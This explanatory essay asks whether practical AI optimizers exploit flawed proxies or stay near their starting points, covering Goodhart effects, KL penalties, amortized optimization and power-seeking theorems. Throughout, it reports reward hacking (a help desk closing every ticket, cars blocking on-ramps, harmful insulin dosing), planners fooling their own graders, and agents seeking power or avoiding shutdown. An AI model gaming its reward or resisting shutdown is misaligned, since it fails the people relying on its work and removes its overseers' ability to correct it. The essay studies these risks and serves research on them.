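# Do practical AI optimizers search for extreme optima or stay near their starting points?

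## Objectives, search and distance from a starting point

Optimization means changing something to raise or lower a number. Nearly all modern AI systems are produced by optimization. A training program adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, called its weights, until the network's outputs score well on some measure. Many long-standing arguments for catastrophic risk from AI involve a system that considers every possible plan and carries out the one with the highest score, which may be a plan no person would want. Critics answer that practical systems don't work this way, because developers train them through many small adjustments, often with a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, and the resulting systems can plan only a little way ahead. How reassuring this is depends on exactly what stays small, such as each adjustment, the total change to the model or how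 far ahead it plans.

### Objectives and proxies

An *objective* is the quantity that an optimizer increases, such as a reward or a test score. People can rarely write down everything they want, so the objective is usually a *proxy*, an imperfect substitute for the true goal. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. Among ordinary drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But when the self-driving cars were trained to increase average speed, they blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while everyone on the ramps stood still. This is an *exploit*, a way to score highly without doing what the designers intended.

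In a hypothetical example, a company runs a help desk and wants to solve its customers' problems. It measures the share of tickets whose status is closed one day after they arrive. The company has ten possible plans, ordered so that each differs modestly from its neighbours, and it currently follows plan 3.

| Plan | What the help desk does | True value (% of problems solved) | Proxy score (% of tickets closed) |
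|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff answer every ticket by hand | 22 | 20 |
| 2 | Software sorts tickets by topic | 33 | 30 |
| 3 | Software also finds help pages for staff | 41 | 40 |
| 4 | Software drafts replies and staff check them | 52 | 50 |
| 5 | Software answers routine questions alone | 63 | 60 |
| 6 | Software answers everything except billing disputes | 58 | 65 |
| 7 | Software answers everything | 50 | 57 |
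| 8 | Software answers everything with stock texts | 30 | 48 |
| 9 | As plan 8, with a long form for reopening a ticket | 15 | 70 |
| 10 | Software closes every ticket on arrival, for good | 0 | 100 |

The score dips at plans 7 and 8 because unhappy customers reopen their tickets. Plan 9 makes reopening harder, and plan 10, the exploit, makes it impossible.

### Three ways to search the same table

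*Argmax search* considers every option in a space and takes the one with the highest score. Here it returns plan 10, which has a perfect score but solves no problems. The company's current plan doesn't affect the result.

*Local search* improves a current solution by small steps, using only information from nearby. Its simplest form, hill climbing, compares the current plan with its two neighbours, moves to the better one, and stops when neither is an improvement. From plan 3, the climb passes through plans 4 and 5 and ends at plan 6, whose neighbours score 60 and 57. The share of problems solved rises from 41% to 58%, and the search never evaluates plan 10. A company that started at plan 8 would fare worse, because the climb would lead to plan 9 and then to the exploit at plan 10. The result also depends on how far the search can reach. If it can compare plans up to three places away, it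 jumps from plan 6 over the dip to plan 9, and from there to plan 10.

A *regularized optimizer* is penalized for moving away from a reference point. Suppose the search subtracts 9 points from a plan's score for each place it is away from plan 3. Plan 3 keeps its 40 points, plan 4 comes to 41, plan 5 to 42, plan 6 to 38 and plan 10 to 37. The search picks plan 5, which happens to be the best of all ten by true value. This result depends heavily on the size of the penalty. If it is below 8 points per place, the search picks plan 10 again. If it is above 10, the company stays at plan 3 and gains nothing. Setting the penalty well requires knowing roughly how large the exploit's advantage is and how far it is from the reference point.

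This penalized search evaluated all ten plans, including the exploit, so a regularized optimizer need not search only near its starting point. The penalty also does not make the score more accurate. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that a distance penalty limits the damage a flawed proxy can do by limiting how far the system moves, but does not correct the proxy.

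### Why the highest scores mislead

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimization collapses the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four kinds. Two, causal and adversarial, involve someone intervening in the system or gaming the measure. The other two require only selection for a high score.

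In the *regressional* kind, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so choosing the highest score means choosing partly for luck. If goal and error vary equally and both follow a bell curve, a plan that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better than average. The score overstates the gain, but a higher score still predicts a better plan. Something similar happens with plan 6, which beats plan 5 on the proxy because the proxy overrates it by seven points.

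The *extremal* kind is more dangerous. Here the relationship between score and goal changes where scores are highest, because people worked out the proxy from ordinary cases and extreme cases follow different rules. The correlation between true value and proxy score is 0.97 across plans 1 to 7 but −0.27 across all ten, so an analyst who had seen only the first seven would have had good reason to trust the proxy.

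Laidlaw and colleagues build this pattern into their definitions. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations that some existing way of behaving produces. They call optimizing that proxy reward hacking if the result is worse, by the true reward, than the existing behaviour. The company began with 41% of problems solved, so by this standard plan 6 is an imperfect success and plan 10 is a clear case of hacking.

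*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measured how often a proxy turns bad in this way. The researchers sampled many small simulated environments, paired a true reward with proxies at varying distances from it, and optimized each proxy under increasing pressure by progressively weakening regularization. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell, which shows that the effect is common but not automatic. The figure doesn't predict how often this would happen in language models, because the environments had at most a few hundred states and the rewards were random.

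Whether such a fall leaves anyone worse off also depends on where they started. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth describes a case in which happiness and beauty compete for limited resources. True value is their sum, but the proxy counts only happiness. Whatever the starting point, fully optimizing the proxy yields about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss for someone who started with three units of each, but a small gain for someone who started with two of each.

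### From rewards to changes in weights

Training a language model changes its *policy*, the rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text or the whole reply, and the rule is a neural network with billions of weights.

Write θ for the full list of weights and J(θ) for the average reward that the policy earns with them. The gradient, ∇J(θ), is a list with one number per weight, giving how fast J would rise if that weight alone grew slightly. One gradient step is

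θ ← θ + α∇J(θ)

where α, the learning rate, is a small positive number. A weight whose gradient is 2 grows by 0.02 when α is 0.01. If the objective is an error to be lowered, the plus becomes a minus, which is why the method usually goes by the name gradient descent. Either way it is a local search, because the gradient describes only the slope at the current weights.

Nobody can compute J exactly, since that would take the reward of every possible reply. Reinforcement learning estimates the gradient from samples instead, in a loop that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail. The policy generates several replies to a prompt and a scorer gives each a reward. The algorithm then compares each reward with the average, and the difference is called the advantage, A. For each reply it also works out which direction in the space of weights would make that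 reply more likely. The change in weights is proportional to the product of the two:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇log π(reply | prompt)

where π stands for the policy's probability. Replies that beat the average become more likely and the others less likely, and the loop starts again with fresh samples. A reply that never turns up in the samples adds nothing to the step, however well it would have scored.

Some algorithms also restrict the size of each update. Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used one, removes the incentive to raise or lower the probability of a sampled action by more than a set fraction in one round. In the next round, the limit applies relative to the new policy, so it restricts how fast the policy moves but not how far it can move in total. If an action's probability starts at one in a thousand and rises by 20% per round, it passes one half after 35 rounds. According to Lambert, training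 runs often last for thousands or millions of batches.

In *How does gradient descent interact with Goodhart*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Garrabrant asked whether following a proxy's slope uphill leads to better or worse results than drawing options at random and keeping a high scorer. One reply compares local search to water running downhill across the United States. Far more of the water reaches the mouth of the Mississippi than Death Valley, although Death Valley is lower. If this comparison holds, local search tends to miss an exploit that few paths lead to.

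Another reply describes an experiment by Peter Schmidt-Nielsen and a collaborator. They used one small neural network as the true value function and trained a second, the proxy, on 50 points sampled from the first. Then they compared random points with points that had climbed the proxy for 50 gradient steps. At equal proxy scores, the points that had climbed had lower true value. When they instead trained the proxy to match the true function's slopes rather than its values, the points that had climbed had higher true value. In these toy functions, the safety of local search depended on whether the proxy's slopes were accurate.

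### Measuring distance between policies

A penalty on distance needs a measure of distance. For policies the usual choice is the *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new distribution P and a reference distribution Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

with the sum running over all possible outcomes x. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, the result is in units called nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

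Suppose the help desk's software answers half of all tickets itself and passes the other half to staff. After further training, it answers 90%. The divergence of the new policy from the old is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 − 0.16, which is about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two policies gives 0.51 nats. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not strictly a distance, though practitioners often call it one. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when the new policy often does something the old one rarely did. If the new policy always takes an action that had a probability of one in a thousand under the old policy, the divergence is ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. If that probability was zero, the divergence is infinite.

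In fine-tuning, the reference is the *base model*, the model from which the training starts. The penalized objective is

average reward − β · KL(π‖π_base)

where a larger β holds the policy closer to the base model. The best policy under this objective is the base model's own distribution tilted toward high-reward replies, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Researchers also speak of a *KL budget*, the total divergence that a policy may accumulate over a whole episode, from first action to last. The penalty became standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on a learned estimate of people's preferences. It is optional all the same, and Lambert notes that many recipes for training reasoning models now switch it off.

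### Close in weights, in behaviour or in outcomes

The claim that a trained system "stays close to where it started" can refer to its weights, its behaviour or its effects on the world. People on both sides of the argument conflate these.

Distance in weights is the size of the total change in θ. The steps of gradient descent are small in this sense, but this distance doesn't determine how much the network's behavior changes. Swapping two internal units, along with all their connections, can move the weights a long way without changing any output. A slight change in weights can also change which of two nearly equal options the network chooses.

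A KL penalty restricts distance in behaviour, which is how much the probabilities of actions in a given situation differ from those at the starting point. It doesn't measure the effects of those actions. Two polite wordings of the same refund offer may be several nats apart and leave the customer equally satisfied. Conversely, the help desk's plan 9 adds only one form to plan 8, but the share of problems solved drops by half.

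Distance in outcomes concerns the situations that a policy leads to. The *occupancy measure* describes how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, usually giving less weight to later steps. Laidlaw and colleagues show that outcomes can differ greatly even when behaviour differs only slightly at each decision. In their simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the policy doses insulin and the proxy puts weight on insulin's cost. One trained policy was only more likely than the original to give slightly less insulin at each decision, but over many decisions the patients' glucose went far outside the healthy range.

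The worry about argmax search concerns outcomes, whereas small gradient steps limit movement in weights and KL penalties limit movement in behaviour. The gap between behaviour and outcomes disappears for a chatbot trained on one reply at a time. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that its behaviour and its occupancy, meaning the situations it reaches and what it does in them, are then equivalent, because no later situation depends on the reply. They expected the two to separate once developers trained language models over multi-turn conversations or with tools, as developers of coding agents now do.

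## The objection that real systems are not argmax searchers

The help desk had only ten plans, so an argmax search over them was easy to run and the exploit was easy to spot. Many arguments for catastrophic risk apply the same rule to every possible plan. They usually idealize the AI as AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every possible course of action, predicts the results and takes the one with the highest expected reward. Nobody could build it. Even a system with ten actions at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ plans, and checking a billion per second would take more than 3,000 years.

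Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes a well-known illustration by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to run the drug trials. Similar reasoning suggests that a maximizer with almost any goal would gather resources and avoid shutdown, since both would help it achieve that goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence.

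Critics often accept this reasoning about true maximizers. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, agrees that for many goals, a system that always took the highest-scoring action would have reason to control anything that gave it leverage. Critics dispute whether practical systems will be close enough to true maximizers for the conclusion to follow.

### Why searching all plans selects for errors

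In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Turner and Baker (2022) agree that argmax search over plans would be disastrous, and conclude that developers should stop using it as a model of intelligence.

Their example is a system for making diamonds. One part, the actor, proposes plans, and another, the grader, predicts how many diamonds each would produce. The actor selects plans only for a high grade. Since the grader makes mistakes, the regressional Goodhart effect applies. The more plans the actor compares, the more the winning plan's grade tends to overstate its value, which is known as the *optimizer's curse*.

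Suppose that all plans are equally good and that the grader's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the winner's grade is about 1.5 points too high among 10 plans, 3.2 among 1,000 and 4.9 among a million. If all errors were like this, the curse would be only a nuisance. But suppose that one plan in a million makes the grader wrongly return an enormous number. Ten plans drawn at random have about a one-in-100,000 chance of including it, whereas a search of all plans is certain to find it.

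Turner and Baker expect such plans to exist for any simple grader people can write down. If the grader is a group of people with 5,000 years to think about each plan, some long sequence of actions will impair their judgement and lead them to report a huge number. If it is a program that counts the diamonds in a predicted future, some plan will exploit a mistake in the prediction or in the definition of a diamond. If it relies on a learned concept of diamonds, some other object may activate the concept more strongly than any real diamond.

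The obvious repairs have the same weakness. A filter for suspicious plans has to be right about every plan. A statistical correction that discounts high grades relies on an estimate of how the errors are distributed, and a wide search will find the flaws in that estimate too. If the grader is smarter, the actor still looks for that grader's particular mistakes. Quantilizers, which choose at random among the better-scoring plans instead of taking the top one, need a starting distribution in which most high-scoring plans are actually good.

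The essay then compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard and behave well at school. The "evaluation-child" cares only about choosing plans that his mother would rate highly, while the "value-child" cares about working hard and behaving well. At first they act alike. Then the evaluation-child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans involving the teacher slightly higher, so he spends less time working and more time near the gym. As he becomes cleverer, he finds stranger flaws in her ratings. Eventually the highest-rated plan is to write odd symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at a particular angle. The value-child may be just as clever, but he has no reason to look for those symbols, because writing them isn't hard work.

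Both children make plans and judge them, but the evaluation-child's goal is a high rating, while the value-child uses his judgement to achieve something else. Turner and Baker therefore blame the extreme form of the curse on the design, not on intelligence as such. Ordinary planners still make errors, but milder ones. For example, a researcher choosing among three projects might reject the best one because of a bad mood.

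The comparison shows that a capable planner need not attack its own evaluator, but it doesn't show how to train such a planner. A short list of plans isn't safe in itself, because training may have already shaped the generator to propose whatever scores well. In that case, most of the selection happened before the final choice. The help desk that started at plan 8 compared only two neighbours at each step and still ended at the exploit.

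### Searching afresh or relying on training

A distinction between two kinds of optimization makes the objection more precise. Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from an AI safety company, describes them as follows. *Direct optimization* means searching for a good answer afresh in each new situation. For a situation s, possible actions a and a score R, it computes

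a*(s) = argmax R(s, a)

over all the actions it can consider. *Amortized optimization* means learning a general mapping from situations to answers and then applying it cheaply. In the simplest case, training starts from a set of situations s₁, s₂, … with good answers a₁, a₂, … and finds the network weights φ that minimize

Σ Loss(f_φ(sᵢ), aᵢ)

where f_φ is the network. In a new situation the system just computes f_φ(s). The name comes from finance, because many cheap uses pay back the high cost of training.

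A chess program that searches the tree of possible moves can play very well given only the rules and enough computing time, whereas a network that picks moves without searching first has to learn from millions of games. Reinforcement learning by policy gradients also counts as amortized, because the reward determines how the weights change during training but the finished network doesn't need it to run.

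Turner (2022) makes a related argument in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that a policy trained with rewards need not pursue reward. Training strengthens the computations that led to reward, which may be for solving mazes, for example, rather than for obtaining reward. A note added in 2023 restricts the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as Proximal Policy Optimization, so it does not cover systems that plan with a model of their environment.

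Conjecture expects the two kinds of optimizer to have different safety properties. With enough computing power, a direct optimizer can behave in ways unrelated to its past behaviour, so its safety depends almost entirely on whether its objective is right. An amortized optimizer's behaviour depends on how well its network generalizes, and is likely to stay near what it learned. If the training data give dangerous actions little probability, extra computing power should help the network reproduce those low probabilities more accurately. The main danger is then misgeneralization, in which the network gives dangerous actions more weight than the data justify. Developers can influence such a system through its data as well as its reward.

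The post gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 that solves AI alignment. The training data contains no such book, so a model that gets better at imitating the data will get better at producing what people today would write if they were guessing at the book's contents, which doesn't bring it any closer to producing the real book.

This argument is strongest for pure imitation. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates new behaviour and the reward determines which parts of it are strengthened, so the data can drift away from anything people wrote. The learned mapping can also contain an exploit. For example, the help desk's software could learn to close every ticket on arrival, and then do so without searching. Not searching at the moment of decision limits how inventive a system can be in a new situation, but it is only weak evidence about whether training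 has already made the system misbehave.

The post expects future systems to combine search with amortized optimization and to rely more on the latter, mainly because learned guesses save so much computing power. The Go program AlphaGo already worked this way. One learned component suggested promising moves, another estimated who was winning, and a search used both. People seem to be hybrids as well, since they handle familiar tasks automatically and deliberate over difficult new ones.

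A system can also become a more direct optimizer without anyone designing it that way. If searching is the best way to produce the right answers, training may build a search process inside the network. Conjecture considers this difficult within a single pass through today's networks, which have a fixed length and no loops. It is easier over many passes, when a model writes text and then reads it back. Conjecture describes chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, as a very basic form of direct optimization. Amortization therefore offers less protection as developers give models more room to write, check and revise.

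### Systems that only partly pursue goals

Grace argues that full utility maximization is computationally intractable, so every physical system that pursues goals is at best a "pseudo-agent", one that pushes towards an outcome without taking every opportunity to bring it about. Grace imagines a range of such systems, with a thermostat at one end and, far along it, a system that upgrades the house, buys research and eventually builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees.

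Useful systems might stay well short of searching for extreme optima. A household robot could run on a huge number of simple rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It might tidy reliably, but it would never discover a strange new way to get a tidy house, and nothing in it would push it to become a more consistent maximizer. A more sophisticated system could forecast sales and plan strategy for Walmart without developing technology to manipulate shoppers' brains.

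Grace adds an economic argument. If maximizers tend to produce bad side effects whenever someone specifies the goal slightly wrong, their users will suffer smaller ones long before any catastrophe. Buyers would then prefer a system that does most of what they want with fewer surprises, just as many employers prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

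Grace points out some of the argument's limits. Users have little reason to avoid harms that fall on other people, so the market will probably favour more goal-directed systems than would be best for society. Although humans may not be very far along the range, Grace finds them close enough to maximizers to be alarming, so a system can be far from AIXI and still be dangerous.

Another version of the objection is that developers remove systems that do visible harm. A system that learns by trial and error to run a paint factory might discover that injuring a security guard produces a red liquid that its sensors count as paint. The staff would then shut it down and delete it. A system that gradually became more destructive would have to pass through a long stage in which it did enough harm for people to notice but not enough to stop them from responding. Because developers would shut down systems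 at this stage, local search would not get past it, even if the highest-scoring behavior lay beyond it.

Developers may also have ordinary reasons to prefer systems that stop early. Suppose a shop asks for the storefront colour that customers like best. One system recommends light green after a few days, while another runs simulations for a year to find a shade that is 2% more appealing. Almost everyone would buy the first system.

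The selection argument assumes that AI improves fairly gradually and that taking control of the world is hard. Even then, it covers only harm that people detect and punish. The same selection can favour small harms that a system conceals, and it reverses if the developers want a ruthless system, as a military or a dishonest company might. A system that can predict its own shutdown also doesn't need to cross the valley by trial and error, just as the help-desk search that could compare plans three places away jumped over the dip.

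### Whether wider search wins out

Even if today's systems search narrowly, companies whose systems search more widely might outcompete the rest. Someone who has compared ten plans and can check an eleventh with no extra effort seems to have no reason to skip it, since they can ignore it if it is worse.

Turner answers that argmax search wastes effort because it uses computing power to find plans that would fool its own evaluator, then needs still more to make the evaluator resist them. A sensible planner with limited resources chooses which possibilities are worth considering and leaves large parts of the space unsearched. One comment on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* adds that an agent that understood the optimizer's curse would foresee the result of argmax search and reject the method as harmful to its own interests.

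This is a good answer to the claim that successful systems must approach exhaustive search, but it doesn't show that a moderately wider search would lose to a narrower one. How much searching helps varies by field. Conjecture notes that direct optimization works extremely well in board games but struggles when there are many possible actions, hidden information or a lot of chance. Competition could therefore push towards wide search in some kinds of work and not in others.

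A planner avoids plans that it recognizes as errors by its own standards. If training has given it slightly different standards from its developers', a plan they would call an exploit may be a clever solution by its standards, and it would have no reason to avoid it. A planner that cares about diamonds and knows its limits is safer than one that cares about grades, but only if its concept of diamonds matches people's.

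A similar dispute appears in the replies to *Reward is not the optimization target*. One commenter agrees that gradient descent won't find optimal policies but denies that this makes the alignment problem go away. The commenter argues that if choosing actions for their expected reward gets more reward than trying to do the task, training should tend to favour it over time. A critic would need to identify which policies training fails to find, and why. The commenter points out that the same argument could have been made to claim that GPT-3, an early large language model, would learn only statistical associations between words and never use their meaning.

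Turner replied with the example of an agent that has learned to collect raspberries, worth one point each, when a maze contains a blueberry worth 100. If the agent never enters the maze, training never strengthens blueberry-seeking. An agent that understood this could avoid the maze on purpose to keep its present goal. Another commenter objected that an agent able to foresee the effects of training could also foresee the 100 points, and predicted that EfficientZero, a system that combines learning with planning, would fetch the blueberry. Both sides accept that training is suboptimal, but they disagree about which high-reward behaviours it misses, and general remarks about local search can't settle that.

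### Whether the risk requires optimality

One well-known part of the case for risk began with optimal agents. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. They defined a state's power as the average value an optimal agent could obtain from it across many possible reward functions. Being switched off leaves only one possible future, so that state has low power. If the theorem applied only to perfect optimizers, the objection would largely defeat this part of the case.

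Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, removed that condition. Their example is a simplified game of Pac-Man with three outcomes: a ghost kills the player, the player survives and eats a cherry, or the player survives and eats an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death is the best outcome in two of them, and surviving is best in the other four.

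A player that optimizes poorly might draw two of the three outcomes at random and take the better one. This player dies two times out of three when death has the highest value, one time in three when death is in the middle, and never when death is lowest. Limited search makes the player less consistent, but survival is still more likely than death under four of the six assignments, the same number as before.

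What matters is that the decision rule is *retargetable*, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. Let A be a set of outcomes such as death, B a larger set such as survival, and r an assignment of rewards. Suppose that whenever a rule favours A, n different rearrangements of the rewards would make it favour B, with no two assignments leading to the same rearrangement. Turner and Tadepalli prove that

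(number of rearrangements of r favouring B) ≥ n × (number favouring A).

In the Pac-Man example, n is 2. The result covers several kinds of limited optimizer, including those that accept any good-enough option, but not a rule that does the same thing whatever its settings.

The paper also uses the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* to link retargetability to ability. An older learning algorithm, DQN, never got out of the first room, so no change in reward could make it leave. An algorithm that can explore further will stay in the first room if the key there is worth more than a sword elsewhere, and will leave if someone swaps the two values. Better exploration makes an algorithm more retargetable and more useful, since people want systems they can direct to many tasks.

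This result is important for the argmax objection because it shows that a tendency towards power does not depend on perfect optimization. But it counts possible reward settings and doesn't measure how likely developers are to choose each one. Turner and Tadepalli also describe extending the result to real agents as speculation, which assumes that different rewards would train different internal goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes later work in which Krakovna and Kramar extend the analysis to learned goals. They argue that an agent whose goal is compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation, though this too depends on assumptions about which goals training produces.

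Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues against predicting a system's behaviour by counting the reward functions that favour it. Suppose someone can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of rearranging the person's values favour one of the harmful acts, but this gives no reason to expect a decent person to choose one. Adding more possible crimes changes the count without making the person more dangerous. Similarly, the number of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown is weak evidence of what a system will do if its developers deliberately chose and tested its training.

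Another example in Thorstad's 2026 paper, called Dreamland, replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. Because Dreamland contains so many states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If agents behaved this way, Dreamland would be an easy safety measure. But if a sophisticated agent would recognise that the states are all nearly equivalent, counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

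Thorstad also distinguishes seeking some power from seeking enough to disempower humanity. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank and almost nobody tries to rule the world, because people have other values that hold them back. Anyone predicting catastrophe has to show that AI systems would lack such restraints, and the theorems don't address this.

These criticisms succeed if the theorems are read as predictions, but Thorstad's positive case for optimism is weaker. One piece of evidence is that GPT-4o refused, and gave sensible moral reasons, when asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. This shows that a language model can recognize an obviously terrible plan when someone describes it, but not what a model would do after long training on a flawed reward, or whether it would recognize a harmful plan that looked like routine work.

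Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but shows that in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. Tarsney assumes an expected-utility maximizer, so this analysis doesn't settle how imperfect optimizers behave.

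A limited optimizer could be dangerous without being an argmax searcher if it had a harmful goal or habit, enough ability to act on it and too few restraints. The case for risk still depends on evidence that real training produces such systems, which no theorem provides.

### The factual claims behind the objection

"Real systems are not argmax searchers" is true, but it is reassuring only if several further claims hold. They are separate, and some may be true of a given system while others are false:

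- Training by small steps usually misses serious exploits, even over long runs. This depends on whether a path of rising scores leads to them, and on whether the policy ever samples them.
- A system that stays close to its base model also stays close in its effects on the world. The insulin policy described earlier is a counterexample.
- Deployed systems mostly apply what they have learned and do little searching of their own. The more options they generate and compare before acting, the less this holds.
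- At the breadth of search that systems actually use, the evaluator's errors are mild. An evaluator may be reliable for ten options and fail badly for ten thousand.
- In unfamiliar situations, and over longer plans, systems behave much as they did in training. Tests on short, familiar tasks can't establish this.
- Developers notice harmful behaviour early and respond by restraining the system. If they reward results without checking how the system got them, selection pushes the other way.

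## Small changes in weights, large changes in behaviour

Reinforcement learning leaves most of a language model's weights almost unchanged. This fits the claim that trained systems stay near their starting points only if the claim is about weights. A small update can greatly improve a model's mathematics or make its answers to unrelated questions malicious. A single action can also do great damage even if the system's behaviour has hardly changed.

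### How much of the network changes

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ten published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, meaning they had moved by no more than 0.00001. The figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained for more than 8,000 steps, was 86%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged.

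The researchers then tested whether training only the weights that had changed could reproduce the results of full training. They noted which weights had changed during a full training run, went back to the starting model, and repeated the run with all other weights frozen. With one algorithm, the resulting model solved 72.2% of a set of maths problems, compared with 69.8% for the fully trained one. About nine in ten of its weights ended within 0.00001 of their values in the full run, and all were within 0.0001.

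A KL penalty had almost no effect on this sparsity. In a direct comparison, 69.8% of weights stayed unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. The source of the training data mattered much more. When a model learns from its own samples, it already assigns high probability to the text, so its weights need little adjustment. Even supervised training left 91% of weights unchanged when it used correct answers the model had generated itself, whereas reinforcement learning on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged.

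Even a small share of a large network's weights is a large number. In the model that changed most, more than two billion of about seven billion weights changed. The changes were spread across nearly every layer and were close to *full rank*, meaning they weren't confined to a few directions. A sparse update could therefore alter behaviour substantially.

### Learning to reason with 13 numbers

Training can also work with very few adjustable numbers. Developers often freeze a model and train a small *adapter* that modifies it. The most common kind, called LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W:

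W′ = W + AB

The number of columns in A is the adapter's *rank*. A higher rank allows more varied changes. Even at rank 1, an adapter for a model with eight billion weights has about three million trainable numbers.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. They fixed some patterns of change in advance, partly at random, and trained only how much of each pattern to add:

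W′ = W + v₁M₁ + v₂M₂ + …

Here the M's are the fixed patterns and the v's are the trained numbers. Many matrices in the network can share the same v's, so there can be as few as one trained number in total.

Before training, the language model Qwen2.5-7B solved 76% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Reinforcement learning raised this to 91% with an adapter of 13 trained numbers (26 bytes) and to 95% with one of 120. Supervised training with the same adapters reached only 83% and 84%. On an average of six maths tests, most of them harder, the untrained model scored 40.3% and a model with all 7.6 billion weights trained scored 55.2%. The model with 13 trained numbers scored 50.1%, about two-thirds of that improvement. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result with larger adapters, which had less than 0.5% as many parameters as the models they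 modified. Models with these adapters, trained on 100 problems to imitate a model that had been through reinforcement learning, matched its accuracy on two maths tests.

Thirteen numbers are too few to encode a method for solving word problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed its style, for example by making it write longer answers. Two of their findings fit this explanation. Larger models, which presumably know more, needed fewer trained numbers. Llama models, which may have seen fewer similar problems in their original training, barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers.

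Both sides of the argument can use this result. If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that a model already has, it is less likely to invent strange new plans. But a model trained on much of the internet has also learned how people cheat and deceive, and a small update might bring that out too if the reward favoured it. Because the experiments covered only mathematics, they don't show how easily this would happen.

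An adapter with 13 numbers can still make a large change to the weights, because each number can shift whole matrices. Mukherjee and colleagues found the reverse pattern, in which a minority of weights changed, but in many different directions. Neither the number of trained parameters nor the share of changed weights measures how much a model's behaviour has changed.

### Broad basins and simple functions

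Most small changes to a large model's weights have almost no effect on its behaviour. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved models' weights in random directions and tested the results on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. The scores stayed the same up to a certain distance, then collapsed. The researchers call the stable region a *basin* and found that it widens as models grow. But when they moved the weights in the most damaging direction they could find, even the shortest step they tried ruined the scores.

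A rough calculation shows why direction matters so much. A small step Δθ changes a score J by about

∇J · Δθ

which depends only on the part of the step that points along the gradient. In a network with d weights, a random step typically has only about 1/√d of its length in any given direction. For seven billion weights, √d is about 84,000. A step straight along the gradient therefore changes the score about 84,000 times as much as a typical random step of the same length. Gradient descent chooses its direction in just this way, so the harmlessness of random changes isn't enough to show that training is harmless.

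The effect of fine-tuning usually falls between those of a random change in weights and a worst-case one. Chen and colleagues found that the change from Qwen2.5-7B to a later official version acted much like a random one, and preserved the model's other abilities as long as it stayed inside the basin. The safe region was narrower for fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset that differed from the model's earlier training data. They also cite earlier work in which one pass through Alpaca raised Llama2-7B's harmful response rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. Most fine-tuning leaves most behaviour unchanged, but the behaviour learned in safety training can be among the easier kinds to disrupt.

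Training also favours simple solutions. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained a small network a million times to tell odd from even handwritten digits. Every run they counted classified all 10,000 training images correctly, so the runs differed only in how they labelled 100 test images. There are about 10³⁰ ways to label those images, yet a few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the runs.

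The researchers then estimated what would happen if someone drew weights at random, instead of using gradient descent, and kept only the networks that fitted the training images. The same few labellings dominated, so they concluded that the preference comes mainly from how weights map to functions. Simple functions, which tend to work well on new data, take up far more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones.

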